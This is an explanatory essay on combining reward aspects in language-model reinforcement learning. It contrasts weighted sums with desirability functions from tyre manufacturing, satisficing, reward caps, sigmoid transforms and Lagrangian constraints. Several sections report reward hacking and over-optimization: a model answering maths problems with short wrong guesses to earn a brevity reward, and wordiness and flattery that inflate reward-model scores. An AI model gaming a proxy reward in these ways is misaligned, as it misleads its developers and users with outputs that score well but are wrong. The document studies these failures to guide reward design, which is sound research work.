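# Targets and acceptable ranges instead of maximization when combining reward aspects

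## How rewards are combined and how one aspect comes to dominate

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by adjusting it to produce more of whatever earns a high score. The score has to be a single number, but developers usually care about several qualities at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, harmless and not too long. Each quality they score separately is an *aspect*, and they need a rule for combining the aspect scores into one number. The usual rule is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each aspect's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Developers then train the system to make this total as high as possible.

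Chemical and manufacturing engineers face a similar problem when they tune a product with several measured properties. They often give each property a target or an acceptable range, convert its measured value to a score between 0 and 1 with a desirability function, and reject a product that fails on any one property. Decision theory has a related idea called *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that meets set levels instead of looking for the best one. Whether either idea could improve language model training depends on how that training works and on what goes wrong with a weighted sum of rewards.

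### How training changes a language model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the best-known version of the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then ask people which of two replies they prefer, and use the answers to train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring replies more likely. Scores can also come from other sources. In mathematics and programming, developers often use a program that checks the final answer or runs tests, and a length score needs only a count.

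Two optimizers recur in the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an extra network to predict the reward, and reinforces whatever turned out better than the prediction. Once a piece of text has become more likely by a set margin, PPO stops reinforcing it for that round of training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use the extra network. Instead, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply gets an *advantage*, a number that determines how strongly training favours it. The advantage is the reply's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore favours replies that score above their group's average, however good or bad the group is as a whole.

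Many recipes subtract a penalty from the reward to discourage the model from moving too far from where it started. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Developers need this penalty because the reward is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in that only imperfectly matches what people want.

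### The weighted sum and compensation

With n aspects, the weighted sum is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where r₁ is a reply's score on the first aspect, w₁ is the weight of that aspect, and so on. In the standard form of GRPO with several rewards, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets it out, training first computes this total for each reply and only then compares the replies in the group. Two replies with the same total get the same advantage, whatever lies behind the total.

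Suppose a developer scores correctness and friendliness from 0 to 10 and gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. A reply with 8 for correctness and 2 for friendliness totals 9. A reply with 5 for correctness and 10 for friendliness totals 10, so training favours it, although it is much less correct. The tenth point of friendliness adds 0.5 to the total, just as the first does. The formula doesn't treat 5 as too low for correctness, or 6 as friendly enough. This is *compensation*, where a surplus on one aspect makes up for failure on another at a fixed rate.

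The exchange rate does the most harm when one aspect is much easier to earn than the other. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and one point for a reply under 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). One problem asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A version of the model trained on correctness alone correctly answered 4, using 205 tokens. The version trained on the sum of the two rewards used 8 tokens and gave the wrong answer, 1.

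Both scores were accurate, since the reply was short and the checker gave it nothing for correctness. A full attempt that is right with probability p but too long to earn any brevity reward scores p on average, while a bare guess that is nearly always wrong still gets the full brevity weight w. The guess therefore scores higher whenever w is larger than p. Lowering w fixes this on prompts that the model usually solves, but on the hardest prompts p is close to zero, so hardly any weight is small enough.

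*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on a small budget, describes the same pattern over a whole run. The system was a language model that answers questions using a search tool. Its reward had five weighted parts: agreement with the reference answer, a bonus for answers grounded in the retrieved passages, and penalties for using the tool too often, for repeating searches and for malformed tool calls. Each part counted whether or not the answer was right. At step 500 the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. The run later collapsed. Verma suspected truncated replies and doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again. Verma concludes that new weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere. Because this was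 a single agent, it shows that the failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, looked for the pattern more systematically. They trained models for accuracy, brevity and clarity together, and compared nine established ways of combining the rewards. On a mathematics test, the plain weighted sum finished with an accuracy of 0.358, which was 0.149 below its peak. How common the problem was depended heavily on the model. With Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum traded accuracy away. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods did, and the ninth failed to learn at all, so replacing the weighted sum does not by itself solve the problem. The nine included a method that adjusts the weights during training to enforce constraints and another, Tchebycheff scalarization, that concentrates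 on the aspect furthest behind.

They explain that in a small training step, an aspect's average score changes in proportion to the covariance between its score and the combined score. The aspect improves if the two scores tend to be high in the same replies, and declines if one tends to be high where the other is low. For a weighted sum, this covariance is the weighted total of the aspect's covariances with every aspect in the sum, including itself. If short replies tend to be wrong, and brevity varies a lot between replies while correctness hardly varies, the brevity term can outweigh the correctness term and lower correctness. The covariances also change during training, so an aspect can improve early and decline later.

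This helps explain why weights are less dependable as a control than they seem. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards that put extra weight on one quality dimension when language models write process models, which are formal descriptions of how work flows through an organization. In one set of results, all three weighted variants did worse than an alternative reward on every dimension, including the one each was meant to favour. With Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), the weights had some effect, but every variant shifted towards better pragmatic quality and worse syntactic quality, whichever dimension the weights favoured.

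### Over-optimization

Compensation would cause problems even if every score measured its aspect perfectly. Most scores are imperfect measures, and the mismatch tends to grow as training raises them. *Over-optimization* means raising a proxy reward past the point where the aspect it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the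 one that the proxy scores highest. As optimization went on, the gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then peaked and fell. Later researchers call the proxy score at which the gold score peaks the *proxy point*.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

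Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty did not raise the peak. It affected the gold score much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues think this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

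They attribute most of the decline to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will rate longer answers higher even at lengths where quality has stopped improving. A weighted sum would keep rewarding the proxy's score at the full rate at those lengths. The experiments do not test weighted sums directly, because they used one proxy score at a time. They also leave out any gap between the gold model and what people want, so they probably understate the problem.

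Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, to find how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. The gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling it requires roughly squaring that number.

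Recent surveys treat over-optimization as a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high proxy reward while doing worse at the real task. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that it arises when complex human goals are compressed into a simple score, models are strongly optimized for that score, and models and their evaluators adapt to each other. Their standard examples are wordiness and flattery, which often accompany replies that people like and are easier to produce than a better answer. They offer this account as a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments above and suggests that the damage starts when the scores are produced, not only when they are added up.

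### What can be said for the weighted sum

The weighted sum remains common because it is simple and anyone can see how much each aspect is worth. Developers can also get the weights from people instead of guessing them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure that starts from a task in ordinary language, such as planning a car journey, and breaks it down into measurable quantities such as trip time and cost. A person then compares pairs of invented outcomes and says which is better. Each comparison is chosen to rule out about half of the weights that are still possible, and the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of aspects. Shi and Knox prove properties of the procedure but report no trial of it with people.

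If all the weights are positive, choosing the option with the highest weighted sum also guarantees that no other available option is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. Such an option would have had a higher total and won. A rule that stops adding reward once an aspect is good enough doesn't guarantee this, because it gives two replies the same score when both are good enough on every aspect, even if one is better on all of them.

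However, a weighted sum cannot always reach every sensible compromise. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) sets out the theory for the design of mechanical structures. A weighted sum can reach every sensible compromise if the trade-off between the aspects is convex, meaning roughly that the curve of best compromises bulges outwards. Where the curve bends inwards, no weights can reach some of the compromises. Suppose three possible replies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two aspects. Neither extreme reply beats the balanced one on both aspects. But with weights that add up to 1, the balanced reply always totals 4 and one of the extremes always totals at least 5, so a weighted sum never picks the balanced reply. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns against weighted sums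 when the shape of the trade-off is not known in advance, because they tend to pick extremes.

Language models, however, choose their replies partly at random. A model that writes each extreme reply half the time averages 5 on both aspects, which is better than 4. Lu and Jiang cite theoretical work in which a weighted sum can in principle recover a whole non-convex trade-off curve, under strong assumptions about randomness. But an average is of little use to someone who receives one reply, because in this example every reply fails completely on one aspect.

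Shi and Knox's defence also draws on an older argument that a linear reward can represent nonlinear preferences if the designer builds them into the scores. For example, a correctness score that flattens out above a certain level can still go into a weighted sum. The disagreement is then less about whether to add scores than about whether they should increase without limit or have a target, range or minimum built in.

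It remains unclear whether targets and ranges keep training from pushing one aspect too far, and how much quality they sacrifice compared with a plain weighted sum. No study appears to have applied engineers' desirability functions directly to a language model's preference rewards. The evidence comes from similar methods: caps on scores, thresholds, rules that give a reward only when every aspect passes, and gates that withhold credit for secondary aspects until a main one is satisfied.

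## Desirability functions in chemical and manufacturing practice

A manufacturer can rarely improve every property of a product at once. In one tyre-tread experiment, more silica made the rubber wear better but snap sooner. In 1965 E. C. Harrington proposed, in the journal *Industrial Quality Control*, that engineers convert each measured property to a common scale of desirability and combine the scores. Derringer and Suich published simpler formulas in the *Journal of Quality Technology* in 1980, and several software packages still use them. *Multiple responses*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, describes the approach as one of the most widely used in industry.

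### From a measured value to a score

Derringer and Suich used three desirability functions, depending on the aim. All of them run from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully satisfactory). Write y for the measured value, T for the target, and L and U for the lowest and highest acceptable values:

- **Larger is better:** d = ((y − L)/(T − L))ˢ between L and T, with 0 below L and 1 above T.
- **Smaller is better:** d = ((U − y)/(U − T))ˢ between T and U, with 1 below T and 0 above U.
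- **Target is best:** d = ((y − L)/(T − L))ˢ between L and T, d = ((U − y)/(U − T))ᵗ between T and U, and 0 anywhere else.

In the first formula, T is a value that is large enough, so exceeding it doesn't raise the score further. This is called *saturation*. The third formula is stricter because the score falls again once the property passes its target. Engineers who only need a property to stay within an acceptable range can use a box function, which gives a score of 1 inside the range and 0 outside it.

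The exponents s and t control how high a property scores when it is between its limit and its target. A property halfway to its target scores 0.5 with an exponent of 1, 0.25 with an exponent of 2, and about 0.71 with an exponent of 0.5. An exponent above 1 gives a convex curve, which stays low until the property is close to its target, while an exponent below 1 gives a concave curve, which rises early and then levels off. NIST swaps the terms "convex" and "concave", but *Some Applications of a Novel Desirability Function in Simultaneous Optimization* (Marinković, 2021) uses them correctly.

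The *overall desirability* is the geometric mean of the k individual scores:

D = (d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ)^(1/k)

If any score is zero, D is zero. Otherwise, a higher score on one property can compensate for a lower score on another. For example, scores of 0.25 and 1 give the same D as two scores of 0.5. A small gain in one score dᵢ raises D by D/(k·dᵢ) times that gain, so improving a property that scores 0.1 raises D nine times as much as the same small improvement in one that scores 0.9.

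Taking logarithms turns the formula into an average of log d₁, log d₂ and so on, which has the form of a weighted sum, but log d falls without limit as d approaches zero, so no surplus on the other properties can make up for a complete failure on one. If some properties matter more than others, engineers can raise each score to the power of its weight before multiplying.

*Distribution of Desirability Index in Multicriteria Optimization using Desirability Functions* (Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem, 2005) lists the geometric mean, the weighted arithmetic mean and the minimum as the three most common ways to combine the scores. So some engineers do add their scores, but only after capping them. The same report gives Harrington's original curves. For a property that should be large, his score is exp(−exp(−a − by)), where a specialist in the product chooses a and b. This curve approaches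 0 and 1 without reaching either, so a bad value never strictly rules a product out, although the score soon becomes tiny as the value worsens.

### The tyre-tread experiment

Derringer and Suich demonstrated their method on a rubber compound for tyre treads. They varied three ingredients: hydrated silica, which strengthens the rubber; a silane coupling agent, which bonds the silica to it; and sulphur, which links the rubber's long molecules. They measured four properties: abrasion index (resistance to wear), modulus (stiffness under stretching), elongation at break (how far the rubber stretches before it snaps) and hardness (resistance to denting).

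The abrasion index had to be at least 120 and modulus at least 1,000. Two software tutorials that reproduce the 1980 analysis, TIBCO's *Special Topics Example 1* and SigmaXL's *Historical DOE Analyze*, confirm that their desirability scores reach 1 at 170 and 1,300. According to SigmaXL, an abrasion index above 170 is, for practical purposes, no more desirable than 170. Elongation had a target of 500 and limits of 400 and 600, and hardness had a target of 67.5 and limits of 60 and 75. All the exponents were 1.

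The experiment took 20 runs, each a separate batch of rubber. Eight runs combined high and low amounts of the three ingredients, coded as +1 and −1. Six more set one ingredient further out, at about +1.63 or −1.63, and kept the other two at their middle amounts. The last six repeated the middle recipe to show how much batches vary when the recipe stays the same.

The next step was to fit an equation to each property. NIST gives this one for elongation, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the coded amounts of silica, silane and sulphur:

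elongation = 417.5 − 99.67x₁ − 31.4x₂ − 27.42x₃

The other three equations also contain squares and products of the ingredients. The desirability functions are first used at this point, when a search program tries different recipes, predicts the four properties of each, converts the predictions to scores and looks for the recipe with the highest D. By NIST's figures, the best recipe is (−0.10, 0.15, −1.0), with an overall desirability of 0.596. It is close to the middle for silica and silane but low in sulphur.

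| Property | Aim | Adjusted R² of the equation | Prediction for the best recipe | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrasion index | at least 120, full score at 170 | 0.69 | 136.4 | 0.33 |
| Modulus | at least 1,000, full score at 1,300 | 0.46 | 1,571 | 1.00 |
| Elongation | 400 to 600, target 500 | 0.62 | 450.6 | 0.51 |
| Hardness | 60 to 75, target 67.5 | 0.75 | 69.3 | 0.77 |

The desirabilities in the table follow from the predictions. NIST prints slightly different values for three of them, but the differences barely affect D. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation between batches that an equation explains, corrected for the number of terms in the equation. For modulus it is less than half, and NIST warns that this fit is quite poor.

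The data contain a discrepancy. Marinković prints the opposite sulphur setting for four of the 20 runs, and only his settings reproduce the 1980 equation for abrasion. With those settings, adjusted R² rises from 0.69 to about 0.95 for abrasion but reaches only about 0.51 for modulus. Derringer and Suich's best recipe had a D of 0.583, a coded sulphur level of −0.868 and a predicted modulus of exactly 1,300. Modulus receives its full score at that value, so raising it further would not have increased D.

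### Three rules on the same 20 batches

The measured batches can also show how the choice of rule affects which batch wins. This comparison uses the measurements directly, so the poor equations and the disputed sulphur settings don't affect it.

The first rule adds four straight-line scores with equal weights and no caps: (y − 120)/50 for abrasion, (y − 1,000)/300 for modulus, 1 − |y − 500|/100 for elongation and 1 − |y − 67.5|/7.5 for hardness. The second rule limits each score to between 0 and 1 before adding them. The third takes the geometric mean of the capped scores.

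| Run | Abrasion | Modulus | Elongation | Hardness | Uncapped sum | Capped sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 198 | 2,294 | 240 | 74.5 | 4.34 | 2.07 | 0 |
| 10 | 154 | 1,690 | 260 | 70.0 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0 |
| 13 | 116 | 2,184 | 520 | 65.0 | **5.33** | **2.47** | 0 |
| 17 | 140 | 1,145 | 430 | 68.0 | 2.12 | 2.12 | **0.48** |
| 18 | 142 | 1,090 | 430 | 68.0 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.44 |
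| 19 | 145 | 1,260 | 390 | 69.0 | 2.07 | 2.17 | 0 |

Run 13 has the highest uncapped sum. Its modulus of 2,184 adds 3.95 points, while its abrasion index, which is below the minimum, subtracts only 0.08. If the elongation and hardness scores could not go below zero, run 4 would have the highest sum, 5.94, even though it snaps at an elongation of 240.

Capping the scores lowers run 13's modulus score from 3.95 to 1, but run 13 still ranks first. The cap removes the reward for excess stiffness but doesn't penalize the failure on wear. The floor at zero removes the 0.08 penalty for that failure, so a batch with an abrasion index of 60 would lose no more than one with 116. Runs 10 and 14 rank next, though both miss the elongation minimum by more than 100. Run 17, the best batch that meets all four requirements, ranks seventh.

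The geometric mean scores 18 of the 20 batches zero and ranks run 17 highest. Capping scores and preventing compensation are therefore separate methods. A cap limits how much an aspect can contribute, but high scores on other aspects can still make up for a failure unless the scores are combined by a rule such as the product or the minimum. An experiment that caps one language-model reward inside a sum tests only capping.

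Better weights can sometimes give the same result. If modulus counts for a quarter as much as each of the other properties, run 17 also has the highest capped sum, with 1.754 against 1.748 for run 18 and 1.717 for run 13. Run 13 still has the highest uncapped sum. But these margins are thin, and run 1, which fails on both wear and stiffness, is close behind with 1.70. Someone would also have to know which batches were acceptable before they could tell that a quarter was the right weight.

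The drawback of rejecting every failure is that a hard limit on single measurements can separate batches that don't really differ when measurements vary as much as these do. Run 13 misses the abrasion minimum by 4 units, about 3%, and does well on everything else. The six batches of the middle recipe had abrasion indices from 133 to 145, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a second batch of run 13 might have passed. Run 17 also won partly by luck. It has the same recipe as runs 15, 16, 19 and 20, which all score zero because they snapped at 380 or 390. The average elongation of the six identical batches is exactly 400, where desirability is still zero.

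### Arbitrary limits, plateaus and corners

Someone has to choose the limits, targets and exponents, and Marinković suggests taking the limits from operating requirements, expert consensus or the decision maker's own judgement. The choice of limits can change which run scores highest. If the abrasion minimum were 105 instead of 120, run 13 would score 0.55 and beat run 17, which would score 0.52. SigmaXL's *Multiple Response Optimization* advises users to relax the requirements if the overall score is 0 and to consider tightening them if it is 1. This is sensible when the limits were guesses, but a limit doesn't offer much protection if users relax it whenever nothing meets it.

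Exponents are even easier to misuse. Marinković replaced the straight lines with smooth curves, then searched for the exponents that would give the tyre the highest overall desirability. The score rose from 0.583, the 1980 result, to 0.860, but the tyre's predicted properties hardly changed. Its abrasion index went from 129.5 to 130.8 and its elongation from 466 to 455, while modulus and hardness stayed almost the same. On the original scale, the new tyre scores about 0.578, slightly less than the old one. The higher score comes entirely from the new scale, which rates similar properties more highly, although Marinković describes the new solution as better balanced.

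A given value of D is also hard to interpret. Costa, Pereira and Lourenço (2011), in *Mean and Standard Deviation Optimization of Multiple Responses*, report the criticism that the combined score has no clear meaning beyond "higher is better". For example, scores below 0.2 are completely unacceptable on the scale of verbal labels that Marinković reproduces from Harrington and others. Yet abrasion scores 0.19 in the 1980 solution, although its predicted index of about 129 is well above the minimum.

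Flat regions also make it hard to search for better settings. Wherever one property fails, D is zero, so a search that starts there has no indication of which way to go. *The desirability Package* (Kuhn, 2016) describes software for the R programming language that can replace each zero with a small number, because with many properties it may be difficult to find any settings that satisfy them all. With 0.01 in place of zero, run 13 would score 0.27, and it would overtake run 17 only if the replacement were larger than about 0.10. This solves only part of the problem, because the failing property's score stays the same until the property crosses its limit. Until then, D reflects progress on the other properties but not on the one that needs fixing.

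The 1980 formulas also have corners at the limits and the target, where the slope changes abruptly. Many search methods follow slopes, and Steuer (1999) found that these are not generally suitable for desirability scores. Del Castillo, Montgomery and McCarville had already proposed modified functions for slope-based searches in 1996. The statistics program JMP avoids the 1980 formulas for the same reason. Marinković's smooth curve is (1 − z²)ʳ, where z is the distance from the target as a fraction of the distance between target and limit. Others keep the corners and use searches that don't need slopes, as Akteke-Öztürk (2025) does in *Nondifferentiable Desirability Functions*. Kuhn starts such a search from 125 different points and keeps the best result.

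Corners should matter less in language-model training, because PPO and GRPO use the value of the reward for each reply but not its slope. Plateaus could matter more, since if every reply in a GRPO group scores zero, none scores above the group's average and the reward provides no training signal.

### Variation and the quality-loss alternative

The standard method calculates the desirability of each property's predicted average and ignores how much individual products will vary around it. Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem distinguish this from calculating the desirability of each possible outcome and then averaging the results. The two methods usually give different values and can favour different recipes.

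In the 1980 solution, the predicted modulus of 1,300 earns a full score of 1, but the expected score is about 0.8 if the prediction error is roughly normal. SigmaXL gives a 95% confidence interval of about 990 to 1,610 for that prediction, which extends below the minimum of 1,000. Values below 1,300 lower the score and values above it don't raise it, so uncertainty can only reduce the expected score.

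A developer who sets a length target for a language model faces the same choice between scoring the average and scoring each reply. If the target is 200 words, a model that writes 50 words half the time and 350 words the other half meets it on average. Every one of those replies would lose points if scored separately.

The main rival to desirability is the *quality-loss* approach, associated with the engineer Genichi Taguchi. Costa and Lourenço (2014) name the two as the most popular criteria for this kind of problem. Quality loss charges each product for its squared distance from the target:

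loss = c(y − T)²

where c sets how costly a deviation is. If a property has mean μ and variance σ², the average loss is c[(μ − T)² + σ²]. A recipe can therefore reduce its loss by moving its average closer to the target or by making its batches more consistent. Versions for several properties add terms for pairs of deviations, which lets them take correlation into account. Costa and colleagues say that, in theory, this gives more realistic solutions when properties differ a lot in their variance or are strongly correlated.

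Quality loss has no cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable, but squaring makes one large miss add more loss than several small ones. For the 20 tyre batches, suppose each deviation is divided by the distance from limit to target, and exceeding 170 on abrasion or 1,300 on modulus adds no loss. Run 17 has the lowest total loss, 1.12, followed by run 18 with 1.30 and run 13 with 1.32. Run 17 is also the best batch by the geometric mean, but under quality loss run 13 still counts as a near miss. If 1,300 were a target to hit exactly, run 13's excess stiffness would raise its loss to about 10.

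Quality loss still allows compensation, though. A batch just below the abrasion minimum but perfect on everything else would have a loss of about 1.0 and would rank above run 17.

### What protects engineers

Capped scores and strict limits help keep this method safe in a factory, but they are not the only safeguards. The tyre engineers also adjusted only three ingredients, within ranges they had tested, whereas language-model training adjusts millions or billions of parameters.

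Kuhn gives an example of a search that leaves the tested region, using a chemical reaction whose inputs are time, temperature and amount of catalyst. The aims are high conversion, meaning that much of the starting material reacts, and a thermal activity close to 57.5. When the search was restricted to a radius of 1.682 in coded units, the limit of the experiment, the best overall desirability was 0.858. When the radius was 2, it was 1, the highest possible score. The settings that produced this score were slightly outside the tested region, so the result depended on the prediction equations holding there too. Gao and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why language models over-optimize a reward model. A desirability function limits how much a predicted property can add to the score, but it doesn't check whether the prediction is right.

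Engineers fit their equations to the measured properties before applying the limits, so all 20 tyre batches contribute to the fit, including the 18 that score zero. On either version of the data, the best recipe lies more than halfway from the middle recipe to the settings of run 13, a near miss that helped locate it. A training method that uses only the final combined reward could not distinguish run 13 from a batch that failed badly on everything.

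Manufacturing measurements are harder to game than a reward model's score. An abrasion test is a proxy for how long a tyre lasts on the road, but changing the recipe affects the test result by changing the rubber. Wordiness or flattery can raise a reward model's score without improving the reply.

Finally, engineers can make the recipe predicted to be best and measure its properties. NIST stresses the need for these confirmatory runs, especially in the tyre example, where the equation for modulus fits poorly. Steuer gives an example in which errors in the equations for individual properties shift the estimated best settings. According to the tyre equations, overall desirability is fairly flat around the best recipe, so small changes in the ingredients should lower it only slightly, but a test is still needed because those equations may be wrong. The closest equivalent in AI training would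 be to have people or a separate, trusted evaluator check the trained model's replies.

The method still relies on maximization. The individual scores have ceilings, but the search looks for the highest D. In NIST's solution, only modulus has reached its ceiling. The other three properties score 0.33, 0.51 and 0.77, so moving any of them closer to its target would still raise D. If an error in one of their equations made a recipe look better than it was, the search would tend to favour that recipe, because the ceiling protects a property only after it has reached its target.

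### A trial in machine learning

Desirability functions have recently been used in machine learning to choose hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training begins. In *Multi-Objective Optimization and Hyperparameter Tuning With Desirability Functions*, Bartz-Beielstein (2025) used them to tune a small neural network that makes predictions from a standard diabetes dataset with 442 records. The two aims were a low prediction error and a small number of epochs, or passes through the data.

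Bartz-Beielstein ran three searches of 50 trials each. The first minimized error alone and selected 1,024 epochs, the maximum allowed. The second used a weighted sum, with weights of 2 for error and 0.1 for epochs, and selected 512 epochs, with an error of 50.26. The third used overall desirability and selected 256 epochs, with an error of 103.89. In the third search, the score for error fell from 1 at an error of 6 to 0 at 6,000, with an exponent of 2. The score for epochs fell from 1 at 32 epochs to 0 at 1,024, with an exponent of 0.2, so the first search's result would have scored zero.

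Bartz-Beielstein calls desirability a better choice than a weighted sum and easier to interpret, but these results can't settle which is better, because each method's answer scores better on that method's own measure. The weighted sum's answer has a weighted total of 151.7, against 233.4 for the desirability answer (lower is better), and an overall desirability of 0.93, against 0.96. Both answers are reasonable compromises, and they differ because of how much weight each method's settings gave to a shorter training run. Bartz-Beielstein also warns that these simple desirability functions may create large plateaus, and says that more research is needed to judge the approach.

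The trial is also closer to the tyre experiment than to training on a reward. It had six settings with fixed ranges, and it measured the error and the number of epochs directly. The desirability score helped to choose the settings but was not used to train the network.

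## Ways to write a target or a range into a training reward

To train a language model on desirability, a developer would use each reply's desirability score as the reward in PPO or GRPO. Besides the engineers' formulas, another template comes from economics and operations research, where researchers were working on acceptable levels a decade before Harrington.

### Satisficing and goal programming

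Herbert Simon described satisficing in two papers. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that people rarely have the time or information to rank every option. He replaced the usual scale of value with a few levels, such as satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A person examines options one at a time and takes the first that is satisfactory on every aspect. The person's aspiration sets the threshold for satisfactory, and it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), he described an organism that survives by getting enough of each thing it needs, without a common scale for weighing food against water.

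Simon's reason for stopping at a threshold was that searching further takes time and effort, and his threshold depends on what else is available. In language-model training, the usual reason is that a proxy reward stops tracking quality beyond a certain level, called the proxy point, and that level sets the threshold.

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper turned goals into a calculation in the 1950s and named it *goal programming* in a 1961 textbook. Each aspect has a goal, and the method minimizes the total of

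u × shortfall + v × excess

over all the aspects, where u and v are weights that the planner chooses. If v is zero, exceeding the goal costs nothing. If both weights are positive, the goal is a target to hit. Another version ranks the goals and considers a lower one only among the plans that do best on those above it.

Operations researchers also maximize one quantity while requiring others to reach thresholds. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this to language models and cites Simon as its inspiration. Its method changes how a model chooses each token, without retraining the model. The researchers scored replies with a harmlessness reward model, and the scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies scoring −12 or more to be harmless. This supports the idea that reaching a threshold can be enough, though it doesn't show that pushing the score higher would do harm.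 The method still maximizes one aspect, such as helpfulness, without a ceiling, and satisfices only on the others.

### Ceilings and S-curves

The simplest change to a weighted sum is to put a ceiling c on an aspect's score r:

min(r, c)

With a ceiling on the reward, extra points count as usual until the score reaches the ceiling, then add nothing. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes such a ceiling, min(r, 5.0), among the rewards it compares.

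An S-curve flattens gradually instead. Their preferred version subtracts the score of a reference reply and applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

σ(r − r_ref)

The result runs from 0 to 1, and a reply as good as the reference gets 0.5. Training usually starts from the model that wrote the reference replies, so early results lie near the middle of the curve, where it is steepest. A small improvement there raises the result by about 0.25 per point, compared with less than 0.01 per point when the reply is already five points above the reference. If the curve's midpoint is well above what the model can currently achieve, early improvements raise the result by almost nothing.

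An S-curve is also flat at the bottom, so a very bad reply gains little from becoming slightly less bad. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) takes the logarithm of the same curve, log σ(r − r_ref). A small improvement then raises the reward by 0.99 per point when the reply is five points below the reference, by 0.5 at the reference, and still by less than 0.01 five points above it.

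The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of preferences, which developers use to train reward models. In this model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers a reply to the reference. Suppose one reply beats a good reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With the raw score and a KL penalty of weight 1, ideal training multiplies the ratio of the second reply's probability to the first's by about 10. With the log-sigmoid score, it multiplies that ratio by only 1.01. A person would barely notice the difference between the two replies, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

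The reference is the "good enough" level. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 replies to each prompt from the starting model and used the score that about 85% of them fell below, which is demanding but within the model's reach.

### Penalties for distance from a target

A ceiling leaves surplus unrewarded, whereas a distance penalty makes it costly. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, consider this reward, in which θ₁ is the target for the first aspect and α₁ its weight:

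−α₁(r₁ − θ₁)² − α₂(r₂ − θ₂)² − …

A penalty on the squared distance from a target has the same form as Taguchi's quality loss. A reply far below the target gains a lot by moving closer, and a reply near it gains little. Above the target, each further point lowers the reward by more than the last. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that using targets doesn't remove the need for weights.

The penalty can also grow linearly with distance from the target, as in goal programming. Each point closer to the target then raises the reward by the same amount, however close the reply already is.

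### Constraints on averages

Moskovitz and colleagues also write the thresholds as constraints. Training maximizes one quantity, v₀, while the average score v₁ on each constrained aspect has to reach its threshold θ₁. The standard technique turns this into

v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂) + …

where each μ is a Lagrange multiplier. At any moment this is a weighted sum, but the weights change. While an aspect's average is below its threshold, its weight rises. Once the average is above the threshold, the weight falls, eventually to zero.

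The constraint can require an aspect's score to be at least, at most or exactly a target value. With an "exactly" constraint, the aspect's weight can become negative, so further increases in its score lower the total reward. With an "at least" constraint, the weight can fall only to zero, and Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the score may then keep rising because training is still increasing something correlated with it.

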